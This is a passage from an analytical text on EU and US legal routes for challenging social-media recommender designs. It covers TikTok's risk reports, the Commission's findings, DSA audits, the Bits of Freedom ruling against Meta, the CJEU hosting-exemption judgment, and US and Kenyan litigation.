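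Article 53 allows "recipients" of a service, meaning people who use it, to complain. The shopkeeper in the local feed has no account but could argue that reading the posts about the shop counts as using the service. Someone who has never opened the app would have a much weaker claim.

A complaint about a ranking objective may pass through three authorities. A user in Germany would write to the German coordinator, which could forward the complaint to the Irish coordinator if the platform has its EU base in Ireland. But only the Commission can enforce Articles 34 and 35 against very large platforms, so it makes sense to send it a copy at the start. Complaining to the Commission has worked at least once. In 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their LinkedIn groups, after civil society organisations complained to the Commission and the Commission asked the company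 for information.

The most useful complaint probably quotes a claim from the platform's own risk report and compares it with a measurement. If a platform reports that its feed avoids repetitive content about dieting, a youth organisation could run 50 test accounts, count how often they receive five dieting videos in a row, and ask what rate the platform considers acceptable. The Commission would then have a specific question to put to the company.

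### TikTok's rating of its own risks

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, focusing on what TikTok calls "Concentrated Content", meaning similar videos that break no rule but may harm people who see them repeatedly. TikTok acknowledges this risk and accepts that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what a person sees.

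TikTok then places repeated exposure in a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the category as a whole, judging severity medium-high and harm "likely". This makes the *inherent risk*, the risk before any countermeasures, medium-high. TikTok rates the *residual risk*, the risk after countermeasures, as medium. It discusses minors and adults separately but doesn't give each group its own rating.

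TikTok's main countermeasure is "dispersion", which is meant to stop the feed from recommending one such video after another. The report does not state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, only that the company adjusts its tolerance based on the latest information. TikTok supports the medium rating with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion acts on videos that TikTok does not remove, so these figures can't show whether dispersion works.

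Some invented results illustrate both problems:

| Measurement | Without dispersion | With dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss videos removed for breaking rules | 900 | 900 |
| Adults who receive five weight-loss videos in a row | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Teenagers who receive five weight-loss videos in a row | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The removal figure is the same in both columns. Dispersion helps adults a good deal but teenagers hardly at all, and a single rating for everyone would hide that difference.

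An average can also hide the people most at risk. Suppose 100 teenagers each watch 100 videos. Ninety-eight of them see one weight-loss video, and the other two see 60 each. Such videos make up only 2.2% of what the group watched, but 60% of what those two watched. A useful risk report would therefore give the number of people with very high exposure as well as the average.

TikTok seems to have had the means to measure this. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) mentions an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, that described a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok did not give these users design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing them with everyone else would show how much the changes helped. But withholding protections can put users at risk, and US senators have demanded answers from TikTok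 about the death of a 16-year-old who was in the control group. A company with good reason to believe that a feature protects people should keep any test of it small and short, and should leave minors out of the unprotected group.

TikTok rated the risk of repeated exposure without showing its reasoning. It also rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as medium, and ECNL (2026), a European centre for non-profit law, found no substantive information on how the company had reached that rating.

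### What the Commission says about TikTok's objective

The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. Its preliminary findings of 6 February 2026 concern addictive design: infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the "highly personalised" recommender. The Commission found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend in the app at night and how often people open it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender, but did not specify how the ranking should change. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

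The findings of 6 November examine the recommender's objective in much more depth. They concern the "rabbit hole effect", in which watching or liking videos about sadness, isolation or body image brings more of the same. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) reports that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to stop this, because TikTok gives viewing time and interactions more weight than the user's stated wish. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

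In an invented formula that illustrates the dispute, a feed adds 0.02 points to a video's score for each predicted second of viewing and subtracts 0.30 if the viewer has rejected similar videos.

| Video | Expected viewing | Points for viewing | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss, which the user has rejected | 45 seconds | 0.90 | −0.30 | **0.60** |
| Cooking | 25 seconds | 0.50 | 0 | **0.50** |

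The user has asked for less weight-loss content and still gets it first. The request lowers the video's score, but only by as much as 15 seconds of viewing would raise it. A penalty above 0.40 would put the cooking video first, so TikTok could argue that it needs to change only one number. It could also argue that people who never press buttons would get a worse feed if the recommender ignored how long they watch.

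The Commission would presumably answer that long viewing is a poor sign of what people want when they are distressed. This objection to viewing time as a proxy is strong for sensitive subjects but weaker for cooking videos. Since Article 35 requires measures to be proportionate, TikTok might offer to drop viewing time only for certain subjects, much as Facebook first reduced "downstream MSI" only for civic and health posts. But TikTok would then have to decide which lawful subjects are sensitive. Dropping viewing time everywhere would be blunter but would avoid this judgement about content.

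Officials told journalists that investigators had deliberately chosen lawful videos that broke none of TikTok's rules. As Martin reports, they studied about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and used the company's internal documents and data. They did not need the exact algorithm, which is encouraging for outside researchers, who rarely have it either. The testing methods remain secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, but the public therefore can't yet judge how well the Commission has shown that the controls fail. Results can depend heavily on the method, as the widely differing findings on YouTube's "not interested" button show.

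*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how its platform works and its commitment to safety. The company can inspect the Commission's file and reply before any decision. TikTok's own risk report may count against it, since the Commission argues that the company had identified some of these problems without analysing them properly. Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission has to show only that TikTok assessed a risk inadequately or did too little about it, not that the feed made a particular person ill.

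### Findings on minors and on Meta

In July 2026 the European Commission issued two further sets of preliminary findings, one of which concerned minors' accounts on TikTok. Besides safer default settings, the Commission wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the "For You" feed. Unlike most of the other measures, which protect viewers, this one would protect the minors who make the videos. It would also make it harder for a 17-year-old musician to find an audience.

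In its other July findings, the Commission accused Meta of addictive design on Facebook and Instagram. It told Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default or risk a fine of up to about $12 billion, which is 6% of its worldwide revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). Those features affect how long people stay, but removing them would not change which post comes first. The Commission has also been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024, but by 6 November 2026 it had published no findings on them.

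The Commission had also not reached a final decision on TikTok's recommender by that date, more than two and a half years after opening the case. It had closed only the part about advertising, by accepting binding commitments in December 2025. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that the Commission could order interim measures if users face serious harm, and that a final fine could reach about €10 billion. The delay is understandable, since TikTok would surely challenge a weak decision in court. But TikTok continues to run the feed during the investigation, and users who were 14 when it began are now 16 or 17.

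### What the auditors tested

The yearly audit ought to catch weak risk reports sooner. A delegated regulation on audits, in force since early 2024, allows auditors to use experiments on algorithms as tests, but does not specify how much evidence is enough. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), the regulation requires only that the evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and leaves the rest to professional judgement.

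Solarova and colleagues examined four audit reports from the first round, published in 2024. They asked, among other things, how auditors had checked compliance with Article 27(3), which requires platforms that offer several ranking options to let users choose between them easily at any time.

| Platform and auditor | What the auditor reported | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, EY | Recommendations changed after users changed their options | How much they changed |
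| Facebook and Instagram, EY | Users could find and change the option easily | Whether the feed changed as promised |
| TikTok, KPMG | Too little evidence to assess all changes to the recommender during the year | Whether the options worked throughout the year |

TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted limits on what it could verify, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. Readers who compare platforms by their audit results could therefore favour those whose auditors were less candid. KPMG's refusal to confirm what it couldn't verify seems to me the better practice.

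In 2024, EY found the ranking options on Facebook and Instagram "directly and easily accessible", but in October 2025 Meta lost the Bits of Freedom case over access to its feed without profiling. The design may have changed in between, and the court applied its own standard. Even so, users recording their screens may notice problems that a checklist audit misses.

Solarova and colleagues trace these weaknesses to methods from financial auditing. Audit firms inspect documents, interview managers, watch procedures and repeat some of them. These methods work for a ledger, which stays the same until somebody alters it, but a recommender keeps learning, so a test in March may not describe the feed in June. The researchers propose adding simulated users whose feeds auditors can observe over time. They read only the public versions of the audit reports, so the auditors may have done more than those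 versions show.

Auditors can also decline to give an opinion while a dispute is under way. KPMG gave none on TikTok's general duty to protect minors because the Commission was already investigating it. This avoids prejudging the case, but it leaves readers without an independent view where they most need one.

### The charge of audit-washing

Critics use the term *audit-washing* for audits that make a service look accountable without testing what matters. Part of the worry is what Solarova and colleagues call "audit capture", in which a firm that depends on a platform for its fees becomes reluctant to criticise it. They mention rotating firms and publicly funded auditors as neglected alternatives. Google appointed EY for its first two audits. The reappointment does not prove bias, and a firm that knows a system may audit it better, but it gives EY a reason to want a third contract.

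The audit results are some evidence that auditors do not simply approve whatever their clients do. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026), written by three KPMG employees, reports on the second round of audits, published in late 2025. Of the 21 platforms and search engines with published audits, 19 received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments.

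The conclusions on individual duties were much kinder:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of figures are compatible because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 30 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would have only a 16% chance of passing them all (0.94³⁰). A platform could fail because of a late transparency report or because its feed endangers children, so the overall opinion shows little about how serious the failures are.

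Gjorgjiev and colleagues report measurable improvement between the rounds, but their employer sells these audits, and platforms may also have become better at documenting what they do. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress in how the risk reports published in November 2025 dealt with public debate and elections. Both findings can be true, because a platform can improve its paperwork without examining its ranking objective any more closely.

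Regulators have also been lenient. The first official overview of systemic risks judged the platforms' countermeasures effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*, but the Commission's later findings on TikTok suggest otherwise. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of that overview, urges the board of national coordinators to examine the platforms' assessments critically and to draw on research by academics and civil society. This would make outside measurements a regular part of the assessment cycle.

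Platforms have now published their third round of reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library where people can search the risk and audit reports with an AI assistant and get page references to the originals. A challenger can use the library to check whether a platform has repeated last year's wording, or whether a rating has improved without new evidence.

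### Trade-offs that are unfair but not systemic risks

Even a diligent risk assessment and a thorough audit would leave many value trade-offs unaddressed. The table applies Article 34 to complaints from earlier examples. The Commission has not ruled on any of them, so the last column is a judgement based on the article's wording.

| Complaint | Possible systemic risk | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| A high reply weight spreads angry falsehoods before an election | Public debate and elections | Good, with measurements from many users |
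| Local feeds spread accusations against private people in thousands of towns | Dignity and private life | Possible, but one shopkeeper's losses would not be enough |
| A marketplace puts the €60 lamp first because it earns more | Consumer protection | Uncertain. Consumer or competition law may fit better |
| A lower reply weight costs new authors 4% of their replies | Freedom of expression | Weak |
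| Most users would simply like fewer arguments | None, unless the arguments seriously harm well-being | Poor |

The last two complaints may still be justified. New authors could reasonably say that the platform never asked them, and users that the feed serves the company's interests better than theirs. But these are objections to unfairness or to having no say, and Article 34 concerns harm. Challengers therefore have an incentive to describe an unfair ranking as a dangerous one. That can weaken a good complaint, because the platform then only has to show that the danger is small.

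The duty to reduce risk also gives affected people no say in the remedy. Suppose TikTok responded to the Commission by showing fewer videos about eating disorders. Some teenagers would be safer, but people who post about their recovery would lose part of their audience. The DSA requires the platform to take fundamental rights into account, but it doesn't give those creators a right to a reasoned answer.

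California's SB 976 instead sets a fixed rule for minors, requiring a parent's consent before a platform gives a child a personalised feed. TikTok lost the first round of a court challenge to the law (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*), but an appeal could still change the outcome. The rule is easier to enforce than Article 34 because the state needs to show only that a child received such a feed without consent. It doesn't have to evaluate a risk report or prove that a countermeasure failed. However, the law doesn't cover adults' feeds, and once a parent consents, the platform can keep optimising the child's feed for any goal it chooses.

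The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would regulate what recommender systems optimize for. According to Martin, it would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, an idea officials took directly from the TikTok investigation. Because of the word "solely", a platform could add one survey answer to its formula, give it a tiny weight and claim to comply. Regulators would therefore still need to know how much each signal contributes to the score.

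## Taking a recommender's design to court

On 2 October 2025, a judge in Amsterdam gave Meta two weeks to change how people in the Netherlands choose a feed on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission had opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 but had not yet ordered anything. A court can act this quickly when a platform has broken a clear rule. Ruling on the ranking objective is much harder, because few laws specify what a feed may maximise. Most claimants have therefore challenged the objective indirectly, for example by arguing that a platform shares responsibility for unlawful posts that its ranking spreads.

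### Who sued Meta, and on whose behalf

The claimant in the Amsterdam case was Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation founded in 1999. It first went to the regulators, joining other European groups in an April 2025 complaint to the Irish coordinator, according to Golunova's *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (2025). Then the Dutch government fell, and an election was scheduled for 29 October. Rejo Zenger, the organisation's policy lead, told Jahangir (2025), in *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*, that Bits of Freedom could no longer wait for the Commission. It brought summary proceedings, in which a Dutch judge can make a provisional order in an urgent case.

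Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code lets a foundation sue on behalf of people with similar interests. Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), the public summary of its summons, relies on a lighter admission test for non-commercial claims that seek an order but no damages. The organisation represented all Dutch users of Facebook (about 9.9 million) and Instagram (about 8.2 million). No individual user had to come forward or prove a loss. The organisation had to try to settle first, so it sent Meta formal demands on 1 August, and their lawyers met on 20 August.

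The claims rested on three articles of the DSA. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender. Under Article 27(3), users must be able to select and change their preferred option directly and easily, in the part of the interface where the ranked items appear. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed choices. Bits of Freedom asked for six orders:

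| Order sought | Decision on 2 October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Stop resetting the feed that a user has chosen | Granted |
| Remember the choice across sections and sessions | Granted |
| Make the feed without profiling easy to reach, using a clear written label | Granted for some screens, without prescribing the label |
| Mark every profiled section "Profiled" | Refused |
| Publish how much each ranking parameter counts, and why | Refused |
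| Explain the choice in a pop-up when the app or website opens | Refused |

### How the judge decided

CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* describes how the judge assessed the platforms screen by screen. Instagram's iPhone home page passed because users could switch feeds there. Its Android home page failed because the switch was hidden behind the logo. Facebook's home page also failed because users had to go through a menu to find the date-ordered feed. Facebook's Reels section, which shows short videos, had no option without profiling, and the judge did not accept a search page as a substitute.

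The judge held that resetting a user's choice breached Article 25. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) explains the reasoning. A user who selects a date-ordered feed has probably thought about it, and does not decide to give it up by opening another section. Having to select it again every time wears people down, which the judge called choice fatigue.

Bits of Freedom complained that the feed without profiling lacked useful functions, so users had to return to the profiled feed to read their direct messages. The judge did not decide the potentially important question of whether this was also manipulative, because the organisation had not asked for an order about it. A claimant therefore needs to request a specific order for each complaint.

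Meta argued that any measures should end after the election, when the matter would no longer be urgent. It also argued that it could not make the changes in two weeks because they would take at least six to twelve months. DSA Observatory points out that, under these two arguments, Meta would have finished the changes only after its obligation to make them had ended. The judge rejected the first argument because the DSA also applies outside election periods. If Meta missed the deadline, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

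Meta did better on timing when it asked a higher court to suspend the orders. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886* (2025) suspended them until 31 December. The court accepted that the changes affected the core of both systems and required testing, as well as approval by Apple and Google. It thought a temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks. It ruled on 28 October, one day before the election that had made Bits of Freedom sue quickly. Most users got the new controls on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the first judgment and well within the six months Meta had called the minimum.

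### The appeal

Bits of Freedom (2026) reports that, one working day before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew all its objections to the finding that it had breached the DSA. Meta said it still disagreed but would contest the finding in full proceedings. The appeal therefore dealt mainly with procedure and money.

On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) rejected Meta's argument that the case had stopped being urgent after the election, because a claim to end a continuing breach that affects people's access to information is urgent by nature. The court also rejected Meta's complaint that Bits of Freedom had not consulted the company properly, since the two sides had discussed the relevant subjects.

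Bits of Freedom lost some arguments as well. It argued that Instagram users would not understand that a small "v" next to "For You" opened a menu, but the court considered the symbol familiar enough. The organisation also failed to bring Meta's American parent company back into the case. The first judge had dismissed the claims against the parent because Meta's Irish subsidiary provides the services in Europe.

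The court raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million because the lower cap gave Meta too little reason to comply. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new cap after 100 days instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €250,000 a day, up to €100 million. The Commission has threatened Meta with a fine of about $12 billion, or 6% of its worldwide revenue, which implies that Meta takes in €10 million roughly every half hour. The court's penalty is therefore small for Meta, and a company that expected to earn more by disobeying could afford it.

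Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but does not reassess the facts. The appeal was pending in August 2026, when Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now seemed to be complying with the orders.

### A lasting choice, with the same profiled feed

Bits of Freedom won Dutch users a feed without profiling that is easier to find and stays on until they change it. The reader who is tired of angry arguments can now select date order on Instagram once and keep it. But Meta can still make the profiled feed the default and rank it however it likes. Zenger told Jahangir that the organisation did not consider the profiled feed inherently bad and only wanted people to have a choice.

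The order on parameters, which the judge refused in the fast-track procedure, would have come closest to the objective. If Meta had to publish why comments count for more than likes, users could dispute the reason. Another court could consider the same demand in full proceedings, with more time to examine what Meta already publishes. Article 27's duty to give reasons provides a clear legal basis for the demand.

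The victory is also provisional. Baneke, Mandrescu and Wolters (2025) explain in *The Bits of Freedom Ruling* that the judge assessed how likely the claims were to succeed without full fact-finding, so a court in the main proceedings could reach a different conclusion. The orders cover only the Netherlands. A group in another EU country could bring the same arguments under the same regulation, but it would have to find its own lawyers and satisfy that country's rules on standing. LexisNexis (2026) reports that advocacy and consumer groups in Germany and the Netherlands have brought most of the known private lawsuits under the DSA.

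### When ranking can cost a platform its exemption

A different kind of lawsuit concerns the posts that a ranking spreads. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a *hosting* service is not liable for unlawful material posted by its users if it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly after finding out. The EU's older e-Commerce Directive contained the same exemption. For the shopkeeper in the local feed, this has meant that a platform could delete a defamatory post after a complaint and owe nothing, even if thousands of people had already seen it.

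On 16 June 2026, the EU's Court of Justice made that exemption less secure with its judgment in *WebGroup* and *Coyote System*, which arose from two French disputes. In one, two Czech companies that run pornographic websites objected to age checks. In the other, Coyote System, whose app warns drivers about roadside police checks, objected to a ban on passing on some of those warnings. It argued that the information came from its users.

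A provider qualifies for the exemption only if it has neither knowledge of the information nor control over it, according to *Information society services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. It has control if it uses an algorithm to determine under what conditions, how and in which order of priority the information spreads. But the algorithm must do this "in the interest of the operator or that of its service", according to the judgment as quoted in Hof's *The Algorithm, Singular* (2026).

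Knowledge and control are separate tests. A platform that ranks a billion posts may not know that the one about the shopkeeper exists, but it may still control that post because it wrote the rules for how all posts circulate. Automation therefore doesn't protect the platform. Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026) notes that a provider that loses the exemption also loses the protection of the ban on orders to monitor everything its users post.

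### How far the judgment reaches

Lawyers disagree about how many recommenders the test covers. Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* takes the wide view that a platform may lose its exemption through any use of an automatic recommender. On this view, X would lose the exemption for the whole "For You" feed, because X's algorithm decides the order of every post.

The digital rights group EFF considers a narrower explanation plausible, that the judges were influenced by how unusual Coyote's service was. Coyote merged its users' reports into new traffic information, which the Court's Advocate General, its legal adviser, described as a new layer of information. EFF still worries that the judges' wording reaches well beyond that service. According to the law firm De Bandt, the Court also left the French court to decide whether Coyote's algorithm amounted to control.

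Some uses of algorithms should be safe on either view. Osborne Clarke draws the line at algorithms that go beyond categorising and indexing, and Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) suggests that platforms may keep the exemption if their technical processing merely makes information easier to reach. Article 7 of the DSA also protects platforms that search for illegal content in good faith, so a spam filter should not by itself make X responsible for everything it misses.

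Platforms can cite recital 22 in the DSA's preamble to support a narrow reading. According to the recital, recommending material based on users' profiles or preferences is not enough to show that a platform knows about specific illegal content. But the recital concerns knowledge, while the new judgment is based on control. In *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, Matheson expects the Court's analysis to have an impact throughout the EU, although both disputes concerned French rules.

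The table applies the two views to some familiar services. Most of these answers are interpretations that courts have yet to test.

| Service | Wide view | Narrow view |
|---|---|---|
| Feed in date order | Keeps the exemption | Keeps it |
| List of posts sorted by subject | Probably keeps it | Keeps it |
| Feed ranked by what users say they want to see | Probably loses it | Probably keeps it |
| Feed ranked by predicted replies, to bring people back more often | Loses it | Uncertain |
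| App that combines users' reports into new information | Loses it | May lose it |

### Purpose as a question of fact

The third and fourth rows of the table differ only in the operator's purpose for the ranking. If "in the interest of the operator or that of its service" is a real condition, that purpose affects whether the platform keeps its exemption, and both sides will have to present evidence about it.

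Suppose somebody falsely posts that the shopkeeper sells spoiled food, and the local feed shows the post to 10,000 people. The company says it ranks posts to help neighbours find useful news. The shopkeeper's lawyer could ask for the memos in which staff chose the reply weight and the metrics they used to decide whether to keep it. If staff recommended a high reply weight because arguments make users open the app more often, the memo would support the claim that the ranking serves the company. The records would instead support the company's account if it kept a weight that made readers more satisfied even though they spent less time in the app.

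The condition could turn out to mean very little. A feed that pleases its users also brings in customers, so a company could hardly deny that the feed is in the interest of its service. A court that reads the words this broadly wouldn't need to compare the company's motives, and almost any ranked feed would fail the test. If a court instead requires an interest distinct from the users', the company's purpose would matter, but the shopkeeper would have to infer the objective from a visible setting, which is the difficulty Franck and Peitz describe. The second reading seems better to me because the first makes the condition almost meaningless, though the second would also make these lawsuits slower and more expensive.

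Losing the exemption does not make a platform liable. The shopkeeper would still have to show that:

1. the post was unlawful, for example because it was false and defamatory;
2. national law makes someone who controls the spread of such a post responsible for it;
3. the post's spread caused a loss, such as customers who stayed away.

The first requirement excludes most complaints about value trade-offs, because angry arguments are usually lawful, and so is a true story that ruins a business. The judgment also doesn't help the history teacher who lost viewers, because the teacher complains that posts spread too little.

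Platforms may also respond in ways that none of the people affected would want. A company that could owe damages for each unlawful post in its ranked feed might remove anything that looks risky, including accurate warnings about spoiled food. Companies could keep their exemption by showing posts in date order, but most would probably filter more before giving up a ranked feed that earns them money.

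### The Frankfurt ruling on scam advertisements

A German court has already used the judgment against Meta. *German court rules Meta liable for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stan, 2026) reports on a case brought by Finanzfluss, a personal finance platform, and its co-founder Thomas Kehl. Scammers had used the company's logo and Kehl's photograph in investment advertisements. Finanzfluss reported nearly 260 similar violations to Meta in August 2024 alone, and some of the posts stayed online for up to 62 days.

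Meta relied on the hosting exemption. In September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected this defence because Meta uses algorithms and advertising practices to decide when and in what order people see the advertisements. It contrasted this with a basic chronological feed. The court ordered Meta to:

- remove the fake advertisements and stop distributing them;
- look for similar copies after receiving a notice;
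- tell the claimants about the advertisements and the money Meta made from them;
- pay damages, in an amount still to be set.

Meta can appeal, so the ruling is not final. It also gives weaker support to a claim about ordinary posts than to one about advertisements. Meta is paid to show advertisements and runs the auction that decides which one appears, so it has an obvious interest in their order, but it receives no fee for showing a neighbour's story about the shopkeeper. A judge could therefore accept the Frankfurt reasoning and still decline to apply it to ordinary posts.

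More encouragingly, Kehl's position resembles the shopkeeper's in that his case did not depend on what appeared in his own feed. He sued because scammers had depicted him. The order to disclose revenue is also useful, because it would produce evidence of what Meta gained from spreading the advertisements. However, none of the court's orders changes how Meta ranks lawful material.

### Design as negligence in the United States

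No federal law in the United States requires platforms to offer a feed without profiling. Claimants there often sue under ordinary liability law, arguing that a company designed its service carelessly or sold a defective product. They first have to get past Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post.

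In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted to their services as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages. The claim focused on features such as endless scrolling, and jurors could not hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts she saw. The verdict therefore supports complaints about features that keep people scrolling, but it gives little guidance on how to rank posts.

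A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties in the state's consumer protection case. Unlike the woman in Los Angeles, a state seeking penalties does not have to connect the company's conduct to one person's illness.

Ranking algorithms have had more legal protection than other features. In November 2023, the federal judge who oversees a large group of similar lawsuits considered the platforms' designs one feature at a time. She allowed product liability claims about weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account. But she held that Section 230 barred such claims about algorithms that promote addictive use, because platforms use those algorithms to decide how to publish other people's posts. A claimant who combines every feature into one complaint about "addictive design" may therefore lose the part about the ranking objective.

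Other US courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 covers ranking. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the appeals court in Richmond rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. It held that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 applied.

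### Ranking as protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution may protect ranking from regulation if ranking is a platform's own expression. The Supreme Court considered this in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. It returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not properly examined everything the laws covered. The majority still said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave.

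That open question is central to the litigation over SB 976, California's parental-consent rule for children's personalised feeds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused a request from NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, to block the feed rules. The court reasoned that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on how it works, so NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members at once. The court did block a rule on hiding like counts by default. Platforms have since had to argue about their own feeds, as TikTok has done.

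In *Recommender Systems as Commercial Speech*, West, Novelli and colleagues propose a way to regulate ranking within these limits. They distinguish moderation, which applies a platform's published values, from curation, which predicts what will hold each user's attention. In their view, curation expresses no viewpoint that an audience could recognise. When a company uses curation to sell products or advertising, they want legislators to treat it as commercial speech, which receives less protection.

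The proposal works well for the shop that puts the €60 lamp first to earn a higher commission, because the recommendation is an attempt to sell something. It is less convincing for a feed that shows a report on a council meeting next to an advertisement. West and colleagues rely on a Supreme Court case about Tupperware parties held at a university, in which the Court allowed the university to regulate events that mixed sales with advice on running a home. But newspapers also use articles to sell advertising, and US courts give those articles full protection. A profit motive alone therefore can't make a ranking commercial speech.

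Moderation and curation also can't be cleanly separated inside a formula. When X subtracts points for a predicted report, it is predicting behaviour, but it may also be applying a view about which posts deserve an audience. That view is easier to recognise if X lowers the reply weight because angry replies spread ragebait. Under the distinction left open in *Moody*, a platform that ranks purely by predicted engagement would have a weaker free-speech defence than one that demotes hostile posts on principle. A law that required a choice of feed would interfere less with whatever the platform wants to express than one that dictated a particular reply weight, which would be especially vulnerable in court.

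Platforms have to be careful about how they describe their rankings in court. A company that says its feed expresses its own editorial judgement strengthens its free-speech defence but also helps claimants who cite *Anderson* to argue that Section 230 doesn't protect the company. If it tells another court that the feed simply gives users what they want, it weakens its claim that the feed is its own speech. Challengers should therefore collect a platform's statements from earlier cases along with its public notices.

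### The Kenyan case over killings in Ethiopia

Ranking can contribute to grave harm even when the victim never opens the app. In November 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, outside his home. Facebook posts had accused him of supporting the rebels and revealed where he lived. His son, Abrham Meareg, had reported posts to Facebook before the killing.

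In December 2022 the son sued Meta in Kenya, together with Fisseha Tekle, a human rights researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They argue that Facebook's algorithm promoted posts that incited violence and that the company employed too few moderators for the region. They chose Kenya because moderators in Nairobi handled posts from Ethiopia. Their demands include a compensation fund, more moderators and a court order requiring Meta to demote posts that incite violence. Unlike the orders in Amsterdam and Frankfurt, this one would change how the platform ranks posts.

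Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. The High Court in Nairobi rejected this argument in April 2025, more than two years after the claimants filed the case. The court allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether Facebook's ranking had contributed to any death.

The claimants will have difficulty proving that the algorithm, and not just the people who wrote the posts, brought the threats to those who acted on them. Meta could answer that neighbours already knew the professor and that the war had its own causes. Logs of who saw the posts, and how the posts reached them, would help to address this. Facebook's leaked plan to test slower resharing in countries at high risk of violence may also be relevant, because it shows that the company had identified alternatives. A court might then ask whether Meta took reasonable precautions. A failure to do so would be easier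 to prove than that a different ranking would have saved the professor.

The daughter of one of the people murdered in Charleston brought *M.P. v. Meta* and lost under Section 230 before the court considered any evidence on causation. Kenya has no equivalent rule that could end the case there so early. But the victims' families in the Kenyan case still need years of legal support to reach a trial, and they may then have to enforce any judgment against a company whose main assets are abroad.

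### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | Cost and time | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch collective action under the DSA | A representative organisation | That the platform probably broke a specific rule | Lawyers' fees in advance; 24 days from summons to first judgment | A change to the interface, with daily penalties |
| EU claim over unlawful posts | The person harmed, with or without an account | An unlawful post, the platform's control over it and, for damages, a loss | The loser usually pays part of the winner's costs; often years | Removal, disclosure and damages |
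| US design claim | A person harmed or a state | Careless or defective design; individuals must also prove that it harmed them | Lawyers often work for a share of the damages; years | Damages or penalties, and sometimes changes to the design |
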